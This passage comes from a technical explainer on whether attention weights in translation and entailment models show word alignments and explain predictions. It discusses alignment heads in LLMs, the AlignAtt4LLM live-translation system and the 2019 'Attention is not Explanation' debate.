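A head can outdo the attention it learned from if its training examples are accurate, even when there are few per sentence. In Garg and colleagues' larger German-English model, merging the two directions left the head only 29.6% of the sure links to learn from, but 94.2% of the links that remained were acceptable. The head also found links that GIZA++ missed, such as one from "them" to "Voraussetzungen" ("criteria"), the noun that the pronoun stood for.

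Training an attention head on GIZA++ alignments hardly changed translation quality. In the larger models, BLEU into English was 33.1 with and without this training, and BLEU into German was 28.8 against 28.7.

Lines from such a head are good word alignments but a poor record of how the model translated. The other heads can attend elsewhere, and the model can rely on them instead. In the versions that use the whole target sentence, the alignment weights come from a separate pass through the decoder, so they are not the weights that produced the translation. This affects the tools described earlier, because the guide to SoftAlignments instructs Marian users to train Transformers with guided alignments if they want to draw the alignments. A drawing of such a model therefore shows lines that the model learned from an aligner.

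Chen and colleagues froze a finished Transformer and trained an extra attention module on the links they had read one step late. The module aligns words without affecting the translation. Its alignment error rates were 15.4% for German-English, 4.7% for French-English and 21.2% for Romanian-English, all lower than GIZA++'s.

### Alignment from the encoder alone

*TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025), a more recent aligner, compares encoder vectors instead of using cross-attention. It runs each sentence separately through the encoder of NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. It then computes the dot product of every source vector with every target vector and applies softmax along the rows and along the columns. Two tokens count as aligned if both results exceed 0.001. The decomposable attention model similarly normalises one table of scores in two directions.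 Both sentences are complete from the start, so there is no decoder step to misread, and a word can have several links or none.

The researchers compared TransAlign with AwsmAlign and AccAlign, which use multilingual encoders that were not built for translation. None of the three had any special training for alignment in this test. The table shows AER in per cent for English paired with eight languages, first for all words and then without stopwords, which are common words with little meaning:

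| Language | AwsmAlign, all | AccAlign, all | TransAlign, all | AwsmAlign, no stopwords | AccAlign, no stopwords | TransAlign, no stopwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 18.2 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Czech | 12.3 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| French | 6.3 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| German | 18.6 | 16.4 | 17.7 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Hindi | 42.9 | 30.4 | 29.4 | 35.6 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
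| Japanese | 46.2 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 35.3 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| Romanian | 28.9 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| Swedish | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 |

With all words included, TransAlign and AccAlign each perform best on four languages. Without stopwords, TransAlign performs best on six, while AccAlign is slightly better for German and AwsmAlign for Japanese. Ebing and colleagues nevertheless describe TransAlign's lead without stopwords as consistent.

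Content words matter most when word alignment is used to copy labels from one language to another, which Ebing and colleagues consider its main remaining use. A program might translate a Swahili sentence into English, label the names of people and places there, and use the alignment to find the same names in the Swahili. On two such tasks covering 28 languages, TransAlign had an average F1 score of 78.3, compared with 76.8 for AccAlign and 73.8 for AwsmAlign, after all three had extra training on alignment. F1 combines the share of the program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. A method that inserts the labels by running the translation model again scored 76.3.

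TransAlign's links would look like an attention drawing if they were drawn as lines between two sentences. But TransAlign computes them without the decoder, so they would be the same whether the second sentence came from NLLB, another system or a person.

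## Source and target inside a single sequence

TransAlign encodes each sentence separately, so it keeps the source and target words in two lists. Llama, Gemma and most other current language models have only a decoder, so they have no cross-attention to draw. Their prompt contains the instruction and the source sentence, and the translation continues the same sequence. When they generate a target token, they spread attention over all earlier tokens, including the start token, the instruction and the translation so far.

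The source sentence gets only part of a target word's attention, so the weights on it don't sum to 1. The same is true with BertViz's filter for sentence pairs. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) measured the shares for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, on 78 test prompts. On average, 17% of the weight went to the source, 81% to other parts of the prompt and 2% to the unfinished draft of the translation. They measured heads they had picked for tracking the source, so the average head probably puts even less weight there.

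If a weight of 1 is drawn as a line ten pixels wide, a target word that puts all of this 17% on one source word has a line less than two pixels wide. Rescaling the source weights to sum to 1 makes the lines about six times as thick, but it can mislead in the same way as hiding an attention sink.

Some of the missing weight goes to attention sinks, but some goes to tokens that carry useful information. *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data* (2024) examined models whose prompt has a start token, a tag for the source language, the source sentence and a tag for the target language. The target-language tag received 3.7 times as much attention as the source-language tag, and the start token 18.5 times as much. The target-language tag tells the model which language to write, but a drawing that shows only the two sentences leaves it out.

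### Recovering the two lists

To draw lines between source and target words in a single sequence, a designer has to mark where the source is, choose some attention heads, and keep only the weights from target tokens to source tokens. Marking the source is easy if the prompt always has the same layout. In AlignAtt4LLM, the order is system instructions, source text, translation request, accepted translation and new draft, so the program can identify the source positions.

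Choosing which heads to draw matters more. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged the attention of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model over all 32 layers while it translated "Heute gehe ich in den Park" as "Today, I'm going to the park". For nearly every English token, the largest weight was on the same German word, "in", so a drawing of these averages would show lines converging on that preposition.

The designer also has to pick the right row. As in an encoder-decoder Transformer, the weights used to predict a word are at the position of the word before it, so the weights used to predict "park" are in the row for "the". In their head-editing experiments, Mąka and colleagues leave out the position where the target word is the input, because the model has already predicted the word by then.

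Finally, the weights may not be available to draw. Fast inference software such as vLLM computes attention inside a single GPU routine and never stores the full table of weights. Fuxa and Macháček copy the queries and keys of the selected heads as the model runs, then recompute only the block they need. The results differ from a reference computation by at most 0.012. Translation takes 25 milliseconds per token this way, versus 64 with a simple implementation that keeps the tables.

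### Token alignment heads

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, offer a way to choose the heads. (This is not the group behind NLIZE.) They found that every language model they studied has a small set of heads that map source tokens to target tokens. Papernotes' *Token Alignment Heads*, a third-party summary of the paper, describes how they identified them. GPT-4o first marked which source token corresponds to each target token, and the researchers kept only the links with a confidence above 0.9. They then let each model translate and checked, for every head, whether its largest weight fell on the right source token. The Translation Score of head $h$ is

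$$\text{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of target tokens that have a source counterpart and $g_h$ is how many of them the head matched correctly. If a translation has ten tokens, eight of them have a counterpart and the head gets six right, its score is 0.75.

The other two tokens don't count toward the Translation Score, although a drawing would normally give them lines. The alignment error rate would treat those lines as mistakes. A head with a high Translation Score can therefore still produce misleading lines for words with no Chinese counterpart, like the "a" in "a world famous navigator".

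According to Papernotes, a head counts as a token alignment head if its average score is above 0.1. This is a low bar, since such a head may point to the wrong token nine times out of ten. Even so, fewer than 8% of heads pass it in models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and about 3% do in Mistral 7B. Most of the heads that pass are in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, two language pairs usually share at least 18 of their 20 best heads (a Jaccard similarity above 0.8).

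When Liu and colleagues switched these heads off, translation got much worse, while switching off other heads at random had little effect. The largest drop was more than 17 BLEU points, according to Papernotes. With its 30 best alignment heads off, Llama 3.1 8B copied the English source word for word instead of translating it.

That failure is informative because a model that copies a sentence also has to find the next source word at every step. Other heads must be able to do this, so the alignment heads contribute more than a position in the source, but the drawing shows only the position.

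### Lines that control a live translation

AlignAtt4LLM uses this kind of line in simultaneous speech translation, where a system has to start translating before the speaker has finished. If it waits too long, listeners fall behind, but if it translates too soon, it has to guess. The original AlignAtt, from 2023, used the cross-attention of encoder-decoder models to decide when to stop and wait for more speech. Fuxa and Macháček adapted the method to Gemma for a 2026 competition in translating English talks into German, Italian and Chinese.

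To choose the heads, Fuxa and Macháček had GPT-5-mini align words in sample translations, scored all 336 of Gemma's heads against those alignments, and kept the best eight for each language pair. The chosen heads are in later layers, unlike most of those Liu and colleagues found. Fuxa and Macháček say the heads would have to be chosen again for another model.

During a talk, a speech recogniser transcribes the English and records when each word ended. At regular intervals, Gemma receives the latest transcript and the translation so far, and drafts up to 16 more tokens. For each drafted token $t$, the program combines the weights of the eight heads, smooths them across neighbouring source tokens and finds the source position with the highest value, $\hat{s}_t$. It goes through the draft from left to right and stops at the first token for which

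$$\hat{s}_t \geq N + b$$

Here $N$ is the number of source words already heard, and $b$ is a margin, which Fuxa and Macháček set to 1. In an invented example, the transcript says "I will meet you at the station", but only the first five words count as heard. With the source words numbered from 1, the program stops at a peak on word 6 or later:

| Drafted word | Peak | Position of peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
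| Ich | I | 1 | Keep |
| werde | will | 2 | Keep |
| dich | you | 4 | Keep |
| am | at | 5 | Keep |
| Bahnhof | station | 7 | Stop |
| treffen | meet | 3 | Drop |

The audience gets "Ich werde dich am". The program discards everything after the first failure, so it drops "treffen" even though "meet" was heard. Gemma drafts the rest again when more of the source has arrived.

In the 78 test prompts, 17% of attention went to source words, with 9% going to words that counted as heard and 8% to words that didn't. For the parts of the draft that the program accepted, the share for unheard words was only 1%.

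The competition's organisers supplied a baseline system for comparison. The table shows BLEU, XCOMET-XL (a score from a model trained to judge translations, where higher is better) and the average delay in seconds, with the baseline's result first and AlignAtt4LLM's second:

| Target language and setting | BLEU | XCOMET-XL | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, fast | 22.4 / 28.8 | 0.748 / 0.875 | 1.81 / 2.00 |
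| German, slow | 26.3 / 32.6 | 0.819 / 0.902 | 2.63 / 3.53 |
| Italian, fast | 30.6 / 40.1 | 0.683 / 0.805 | 1.76 / 1.98 |
| Italian, slow | 37.3 / 44.5 | 0.781 / 0.841 | 3.30 / 3.48 |
| Chinese, fast | 40.9 / 36.0 | 0.750 / 0.743 | 1.91 / 1.95 |
| Chinese, slow | 43.9 / 39.9 | 0.795 / 0.778 | 3.48 / 3.27 |

For German and Italian, the fast version of AlignAtt4LLM beat even the slow baseline, so the extra delay can't explain its lead. For Chinese, it did worse than the baseline on both quality scores. On a third score, chrF, which compares short character sequences, it was slightly ahead in the fast setting and level in the slow one.

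Fuxa and Macháček suspect that Gemma's Chinese is weak. That may be part of the reason, but translating live also lowered Gemma's score more in Chinese than in the other languages. In the slow setting, its Chinese score was 8.7 BLEU points lower than when it translated the complete recording, compared with 5.9 in German and 5.4 in Italian. Errors in the alignment heads are an unlikely cause, because the Chinese heads had the highest Translation Score of the three sets. Differences in word order may matter more, since a system that outputs words in Chinese order sometimes has to wait for the end of an English phrase before it can start translating it.

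### Why a good stopping rule is weak evidence about word choice

The rule only checks whether the peak is on a word already heard, so some errors that would mislead a reader don't affect it. If "dich" had its peak on "meet" instead of "you", the drawing would contain a false link, but the program would make the same decision.

In Fuxa and Macháček's own comparison, the rule worked about as well with much less accurate alignments. For German, the eight selected heads found the right source token for 90.4% of the aligned words, while all 336 heads together found it for only 68.5%. Yet running the live system with all 336 caused no measurable loss of quality (XCOMET-XL was 0.885, compared with 0.879 for the eight) and raised the average delay only from 1.96 to 2.06 seconds.

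The size of the peak didn't matter in the competition either. The program can require a minimum weight at the peak or a minimum share for the source, but Fuxa and Macháček set both to zero. A source word with a weight of 0.02 could therefore determine whether the translation continued, if every other source word had a lower weight.

Most importantly, the program reads the attention weights without changing them. It shortens a draft that Gemma has already generated, and nobody tested whether different weights would have led to different words. Gemma may have produced "Bahnhof" mainly through the other 328 heads or from the rest of the prompt. Even then, the eight heads would be a good guide to timing, because they would show how far through the source the translation had got.

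The baseline comparison can't settle this, because it is between two complete systems. A more direct test of the lines would keep Gemma and the speech recogniser and replace only the stopping rule, for example with one that always holds back the last two words.

### Heads found by causal tests

Liu and colleagues first chose heads by where they attend, and then switched them off. Other researchers first change the heads, and then select those whose change affects the translation. There is little evidence so far that the two methods find the same heads. If they did, an alignment drawing would also show the parts of the model that matter most.

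Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, gave models five example translations followed by a sentence to translate. They then spoiled the examples in one of two ways, by putting the translations into other languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. For each head $h$, they took its average output $\bar{a}_h$ from intact prompts, inserted it into the run with the spoiled prompt $\tilde{c}$, and measured how much more probable the correct next token $y$ became:

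$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \tilde{c},\, a_h \leftarrow \bar{a}_h) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c})$$

Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. The heads that restored the right language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. Adding the typical outputs of about 1% of heads of each kind made Gemma 3 12B translate without any instruction, about as well as it did with one.

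Lasnier and colleagues looked for the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had reported for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and found none of them among the heads their own method identified. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods, and the formula makes the reason clearer. Both prompts contain the same sentence to translate, so a head that finds the source words may already work normally in the spoiled run. Also, $\bar{a}_h$ is an average over many sentences, which removes most of the information about any one of them. The test can find heads that carry the instruction to translate and the target language, but it is poorly suited to finding heads that pick out the next source word. The lack of overlap therefore doesn't show that alignment heads are unimportant.

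In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) kept a correct translation fixed, changed the source sentence, and estimated how much each attention head contributed to making the translation more probable after the matching source than after a different one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest heads were in layers 13 and 14, and most of the top heads were the same for all 56 source-target language pairs. Switching off the ten most helpful heads lowered BLEU about twice as much as switching off ten random heads from the same layers.

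That control is stricter than drawing random heads from the whole model, because middle layers may matter for translation in general. If Liu and colleagues drew their random heads from all layers, some of the damage they measured may be due to the heads' layer rather than their role in alignment.

This test comes closer to what an alignment head does, since it identifies heads that carry information about the source. But Brinton and colleagues measured each head only at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote its first word. A head that finds "Park" just before the model writes "park" acts after that point. Like Liu and colleagues, they studied Llama 3.1 8B and found their heads mainly in the middle layers, but they don't compare the two sets of heads, so the overlap is unknown.

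*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to connecting the two approaches. It uses causal tests to identify important heads, then examines where they attend. Some attend mostly to source words, others to words such as "English" or to the colon that marks where the translation should start, and a third group attends evenly across the context. A two-list drawing of source and target words can show the first group properly, but it omits the second group's main lines because they lead to tokens in neither list.

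Causal tests don't always agree with each other either. Lasnier and colleagues applied their own test to the same Llama 2 model and found that four of that study's five most important heads affected the choice of language, but the one it had ranked first had almost no effect.

### Heads that align words in other tasks

Heads that seem to align words may also have other functions. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) hid a fact in a long text, usually in English, and asked about it in another language. They looked for heads whose largest weight fell on the word in the text that matched the word being written. These "retrieval-transition heads" are alignment heads chosen on a different task. The researchers ran the causal test afterwards. Between 3% and 8% of heads scored above 0.1, similar to the share Liu and colleagues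 found at the same threshold.

Patel and colleagues compared them with ordinary retrieval heads, which copy words within one language. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the two top-15 lists shared two heads for English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. This suggests that finding a translation and finding an identical word depend largely on different heads. Patel and colleagues didn't measure the overlap with Liu and colleagues' heads.

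They then switched off 25 retrieval-transition heads in Llama 3.1 8B and gave it maths problems in a single language. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy in English fell from 73.2% to 3.6%. Switching off 25 retrieval heads instead lowered the average to 38.9%, and switching off 25 random heads lowered it to 52.0%. Brinton and colleagues also found that switching off their translation heads weakened the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, but on grammar the damage was about the same as with random heads.

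The labels behind such scores also contain errors. Patel and colleagues checked their automatic aligner against human-made links for 1,644 Chinese word pieces and found that a third of its links were wrong. Liu and colleagues and Fuxa and Macháček also relied on language models for their reference links, so a Translation Score partly measures agreement with another model.

In a drawing made from alignment heads, a thick line is a good clue to which source word a target word corresponds to. The drawing is less useful for finding the cause of a fault. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the 1% of Gemma 3 12B's heads that most influenced the choice of language, translations out of English mixed several languages in one sentence. A developer who drew only the alignment heads for such output could find every line in the right place, because the drawing would leave out the heads at fault.

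## Do the lines explain the model's decision?

Older models, unlike Transformers, have a single table of attention weights, so a drawing can show all of it. But researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the lines explain the model's decision, partly because they mean different things by "explain".

### Three ways to read a thick line

Suppose an entailment model labels a sentence pair as a contradiction, and the drawing has a thick line to the premise word "asleep". A reader might draw any of these conclusions:

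| Conclusion | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this position a large weight. | This needs no test, because the drawing shows the weights that the model used. |
| The output would be different without this weight. | Move the weight elsewhere, keep everything else the same and rerun the rest of the model. |
| The word "asleep" is the reason for the output. | Remove the word from the sentence, rerun the whole model and compare the effect with that of removing other words. |

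The "green tea" edit in NLIZE altered an attention weight, and the predicted label changed. Such an edit leaves the encoder's vectors unchanged, so if those vectors mix information from neighbouring words, it can't show which word supplied the information. Removing the word is a better test, but the shortened sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, and if two words carry the same information, removing one may have no effect.

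The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the premise has only two positions, "is" and "asleep", and the encoder has spread the meaning of "asleep" to both. In this invented example, the vector at "asleep" favours contradiction with a strength of 3.0 and the vector at "is" with a strength of 2.8. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is

$$0.9 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 2.8 = 2.98$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 if there are two possible labels. Swapping the weights gives 2.82 and a probability of 0.94, so the thick line seems not to matter. But if someone deletes "asleep", only "is" remains, with a strength of perhaps 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.52. The word was decisive although its weight was not.

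Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it looks right to a reader. A drawing of attention can easily be plausible without being faithful.

### Jain and Wallace's tests

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and the SNLI entailment data.

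Jain and Wallace's entailment model is simpler than the one in NLIZE. It compresses the whole hypothesis into one vector and uses it to give each premise word a single weight. A drawing would therefore show the hypothesis as one point, with a line to each premise word. They deliberately left out models that compare the two sentences word by word, such as the decomposable attention model.

They compared the weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction reacts to a tiny change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how far the prediction moves, using the total variation distance between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

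$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

If the three labels go from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the distance is 0.10.

The table shows how well the rankings of premise words agreed, as an average Kendall's tau. The last column is for a version of the model whose encoder processes each word separately:

| Label | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Gradient, words encoded separately |
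|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Contradiction | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Entailment | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means that the two measures put a pair of words in the same order 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The measures agreed more when the encoder didn't mix information between words, so Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes much of the disagreement.

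The entailment results are weaker evidence against attention than the others. On every dataset except SNLI, the gradient agreed with leave-one-out much better than attention did. The tau of about 0.4 on SNLI may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of ranking the words by any method. Kendall's tau also counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters. Jain and Wallace admit that attention may agree better with the other measures on the few most important words, and that there is no objective threshold for how strong the agreement should be.

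They then changed the weights. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For a negative film review in which "waste" had a large weight, the median change was only 0.006. In another experiment, they searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In one SNLI example, the replacement weights changed the prediction by 0.002. The premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop and holding up his bike, and the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot".

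The exceptions included a model that had to recognise diabetes from hospital records. Changing its attention weights had a large effect on its predictions for patients it had classed as diabetic, probably because a few words were enough to identify the condition. But in many cases from every dataset, very different weights led to nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody should use attention weights to pick out the words "responsible for" a prediction.

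### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other importance measures convincing, but not the experiments with replaced weights. They point out that the part of the model that computes the attention weights was trained together with all the other parts. Jain and Wallace replaced its output with weights that it might never have produced.

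They also chose these weights separately for each text, which makes a match easy to find. The average film review has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number. SNLI texts average only 14 tokens, but 14 weights still give the search plenty of freedom to match three label probabilities.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Even if other weights could have led to the same prediction, the model's own weights may still be an accurate account of it. This argument defends attention well as a plausible explanation, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if a model could make the same prediction with several very different sets of weights, it can't be understood from its attention alone.

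They proposed checking whether a model needs attention at all before arguing about what its weights mean. They retrained classifiers with equal weights for all words and compared F1 scores:

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
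| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three tasks, the model did almost as well without learned attention weights, so replacing the weights there is a poor test of attention.

In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the learned weights hold useful information about the words by using them in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model had an F1 score of 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights were also the best of the three on the other tasks tested, so they are not arbitrary. But a weight can mark a generally informative word without causing a particular prediction.

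Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention weights can accompany similar predictions, even when a single trained model has to produce the weights for a whole dataset. Developers can also train a model so that its attention weights hide the words it relies on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply weakens the argument based on replacing attention weights, but it does less to show that attention explains the model's decision. It covers only classification with two labels, and they list entailment as future work.

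### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth and colleagues argue in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that critics such as Jain and Wallace based their conclusions mostly on text classification, where attention matters little. When a model classifies a single text, its attention weights depend on that text alone, and the researchers compare them to a gate that lets some words through more than others. In translation and entailment, the weights also depend on a second text or on the words the model has written so far.

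They trained several models of the older type and changed the weights only when testing them. The scores are accuracy in per cent for the first six rows and BLEU for the last two:

| Data | Original weights | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 83.4 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| IMDb film reviews | 90.7 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News articles | 96.4 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
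| SNLI entailment | 75.7 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI entailment | 61.1 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News translation | 12.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The design of the entailment model accounts for much of this contrast. As in Jain and Wallace's version, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of premise vectors, so the hypothesis can affect the answer only through the weights. With equal weights, the model would give the premise "A boy ate an apple" the same label whatever the hypothesis. Both entailment scores fall to about 33%, the score expected from guessing among three labels.

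So the weights are essential in this model, but a thick line doesn't necessarily lead to the word that decided the answer. The weights may partly encode the hypothesis for the classifier. Peter, Nix and Ney found something similar in translation, where their network learned to pass on the target word through the attention weights. In the decomposable attention model, the classifier also gets information directly from the hypothesis words, so equal weights might harm its predictions less.

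The translation result also needs care because these models had learned to depend on attention. The changed weights affected every word of the output, so early mistakes could cause later ones. When Vashishth and colleagues also kept the weights equal during training, the model scored 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k. A model can evidently learn to translate to some extent with equal weights.

They also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people said yes for 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of questions about short invented stories. Shuffling the weights lowered the share of correct predictions from 91% to 84% for the reviews and from 98% to 24% for the questions. The original weights looked sensible in both tasks, but only the question-answering model depended heavily on them.

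When the researchers shuffled the attention weights in BERT, accuracy fell substantially even on single texts, so the distinction between one text and two doesn't extend to self-attention. They attribute the drop to self-attention computing a separate set of weights for every token.

### Which translated words survive a change of weights

The experiment by Moradi and colleagues, described in the section on editing weights, avoids the build-up of errors because it changes the weights for one output word at a time. In it, 68% of function words and 21% of content words stayed the same under at least one of the three substitute weightings. Function words also made up 68% of the output, so about 53% of all words stayed the same.

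The content words that survived most often suggest why. They include "bit" (88%), "course" (87%), "thing" (79%) and "states" (73%), while "really" survived only 37% of the time and "just" 29%. "Course" often follows "of", and "states" often follows "united", so the English words already written probably made these words easy to predict. The line from such a word to its German counterpart can be a correct alignment even if the model didn't need it to choose the word.

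But the preceding words alone are rarely enough. When Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to zero, only commas stayed the same. When they put all the weight on the last source position, 20% of function words and 2% of content words stayed the same. Most function words apparently need some information from the source, but it matters less which position it comes from.

The end mark, which nearly always survived, is the clearest case where attention lines mislead. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that certain units in the network track the translation's length, so they advise against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early.

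Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about disconnected weights also applies here, but less strongly, because the three substitutes follow fixed rules and nobody searched for the weights that would best preserve each word. The results also support attention to some extent, since the output did depend on the weights for most content words. However, the experiment didn't test whether the output depended on the word printed at the end of the thickest line.

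### Poor alignments can still reflect the prediction

Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded that attention in a Transformer aligns words badly but largely explains the model's predictions. Both can be true because an alignment links a target word only to source words, while the model also uses the target words it has already written.

The decoder's vector $s$ holds information about those target words. Cross-attention adds information from the source to it, which gives, leaving out normalisation,

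$$s' = s + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of source token $j$. In the German-to-English model that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained, the value vector of the end mark had a length of almost zero. If the end mark gets a weight of 0.9, the other source tokens share the remaining 0.1, and the sum is small. The next word then depends mostly on $s$, and so on the translation so far.

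A thick line to the end mark is therefore a wrong alignment but a useful sign that the source contributed little. In each of five training runs, the model developed a token of this kind, which was the end mark in four runs and the final punctuation mark in the other.

To measure the two contributions separately, they added a little random noise to the vectors of all the source words, repeated this $N$ times, and calculated how much the probability of the target word varied:

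$$C_S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (P_n - \bar{P})^2$$

$P_n$ is the word's probability in run $n$, and $\bar{P}$ is the average. They repeated this with noise on the target words already written. For example, noise on the source might give a word probabilities of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, while noise on the preceding target words gives 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The variances are then about 0.00007 and 0.015, so the word depends far more on the preceding target words.

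The main example is a speech that begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen". When the model produced "gentlemen", the words it had already written contributed heavily, and "ladies" was the most influential word. Yet most of the cross-attention went to uninformative tokens at the end of the source. The same happened with "by" after "begin" and "for" after "thanking". The name "Burtone" consists of three pieces in the model's vocabulary. The model relied almost entirely on the source to produce the first piece, but it also used the earlier pieces to produce the other two.

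Lines to the final tokens accounted for 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer. When the researchers ignored these tokens and took each word's strongest remaining line, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. The model often still attended slightly to the right word, but a thicker line to a final token hid this.

The evidence that attention "largely" explains predictions is thinner. Apart from a single sentence worked through in detail, it consists mainly of the share of each type of word that gave the final tokens more than half of its attention:

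| Type of target word | Share |
|---|---|
| Adpositions, such as "by" and "for" | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

The top and bottom of the table mostly fit the idea that words easy to predict from the preceding text need less from the source. Determiners and auxiliary verbs are harder to explain. When Moradi and colleagues substituted other attention weights in an older type of model, it still produced "the" 82% of the time and "is" 88%. If the Transformer behaved similarly, such words could have lines to ordinary source words without depending much on them. A thick line to a source word may therefore be weaker evidence that the word was important than a thick line to the end mark is that the source was unimportant.

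Ferrando and Costa-jussà also didn't test whether the next word changes when attention is forced away from the end mark. That test would show whether the model needs to ignore the source to write "gentlemen".

Later methods try to measure influences that a drawing of cross-attention leaves out. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) follows contributions through all the layers and scores source words and preceding target words separately. A drawing of these scores would need a third list of words, for the translation so far, in addition to the source and target lists.

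*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that an explanation should also change with the output word being explained, which weights computed in advance can't do. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) measures how much each source token raises the score of a chosen target word, even one that the model ranked low. With this method, the alignment error rate in the best layer was 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights. In M2M, a multilingual model, the rates were 27.3% and 96.4%.

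### Attention to speech

The same questions arise in speech transcription and translation. Programs use cross-attention to estimate when each word was spoken, and AlignAtt uses it to determine when to continue a live translation. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weights also show which parts of a recording influenced each output token.

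They compared attention with a method that hides random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measures how the model's predictions change. They then did the same with the encoder's output, which is what cross-attention actually draws on. These are the correlations for two multilingual models, with attention averaged over all heads and layers:

| Speech and output text | Correlation with parts of the recording | Correlation with encoder output |
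|---|---|---|
| English to English | 0.62–0.63 | 0.71–0.72 |
| English to Italian | 0.55 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Italian to Italian | 0.54 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Italian to English | 0.49 | 0.52–0.63 |

The second column is higher throughout, as expected if the encoder mixes information from different moments. But even in that column the match is far from perfect, so mixing can't be the only reason attention and influence differ.

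Papi and colleagues write that attention captures only about half of the input's relevance, but this treats the correlations as shares. The usual way to get a share is to square the correlation, so correlations of 0.49 to 0.63 mean that one measure accounts for 24% to 40% of the variation in the other. The researchers had also adjusted the attention weights to reduce the effect of attention sinks, so the raw weights might match relevance less well.

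In the last layer of a smaller English model, the eight individual heads had correlations of 0.32 to 0.52 with the recording, while their average reached 0.59. A user who picks one clear-looking head may therefore get a less accurate account than one who averages the whole layer.

For that smaller model, they also gradually deleted the parts of the recording that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription got worse. A higher score means the deleted parts mattered more. Attention scored 41.2. The maps of influence scored 52.9 when reduced to the same time steps as attention, and 91.3 at full detail, which includes sound frequency. The fair comparison is between 41.2 and 52.9, since attention has no information about frequency.

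Attention is still attractive because it takes almost no extra computation. The smaller model transcribed the test recordings in about two and a half minutes and produced the attention weights in the process, while computing the maps of influence took about 27 hours.

### Recent evidence from language models

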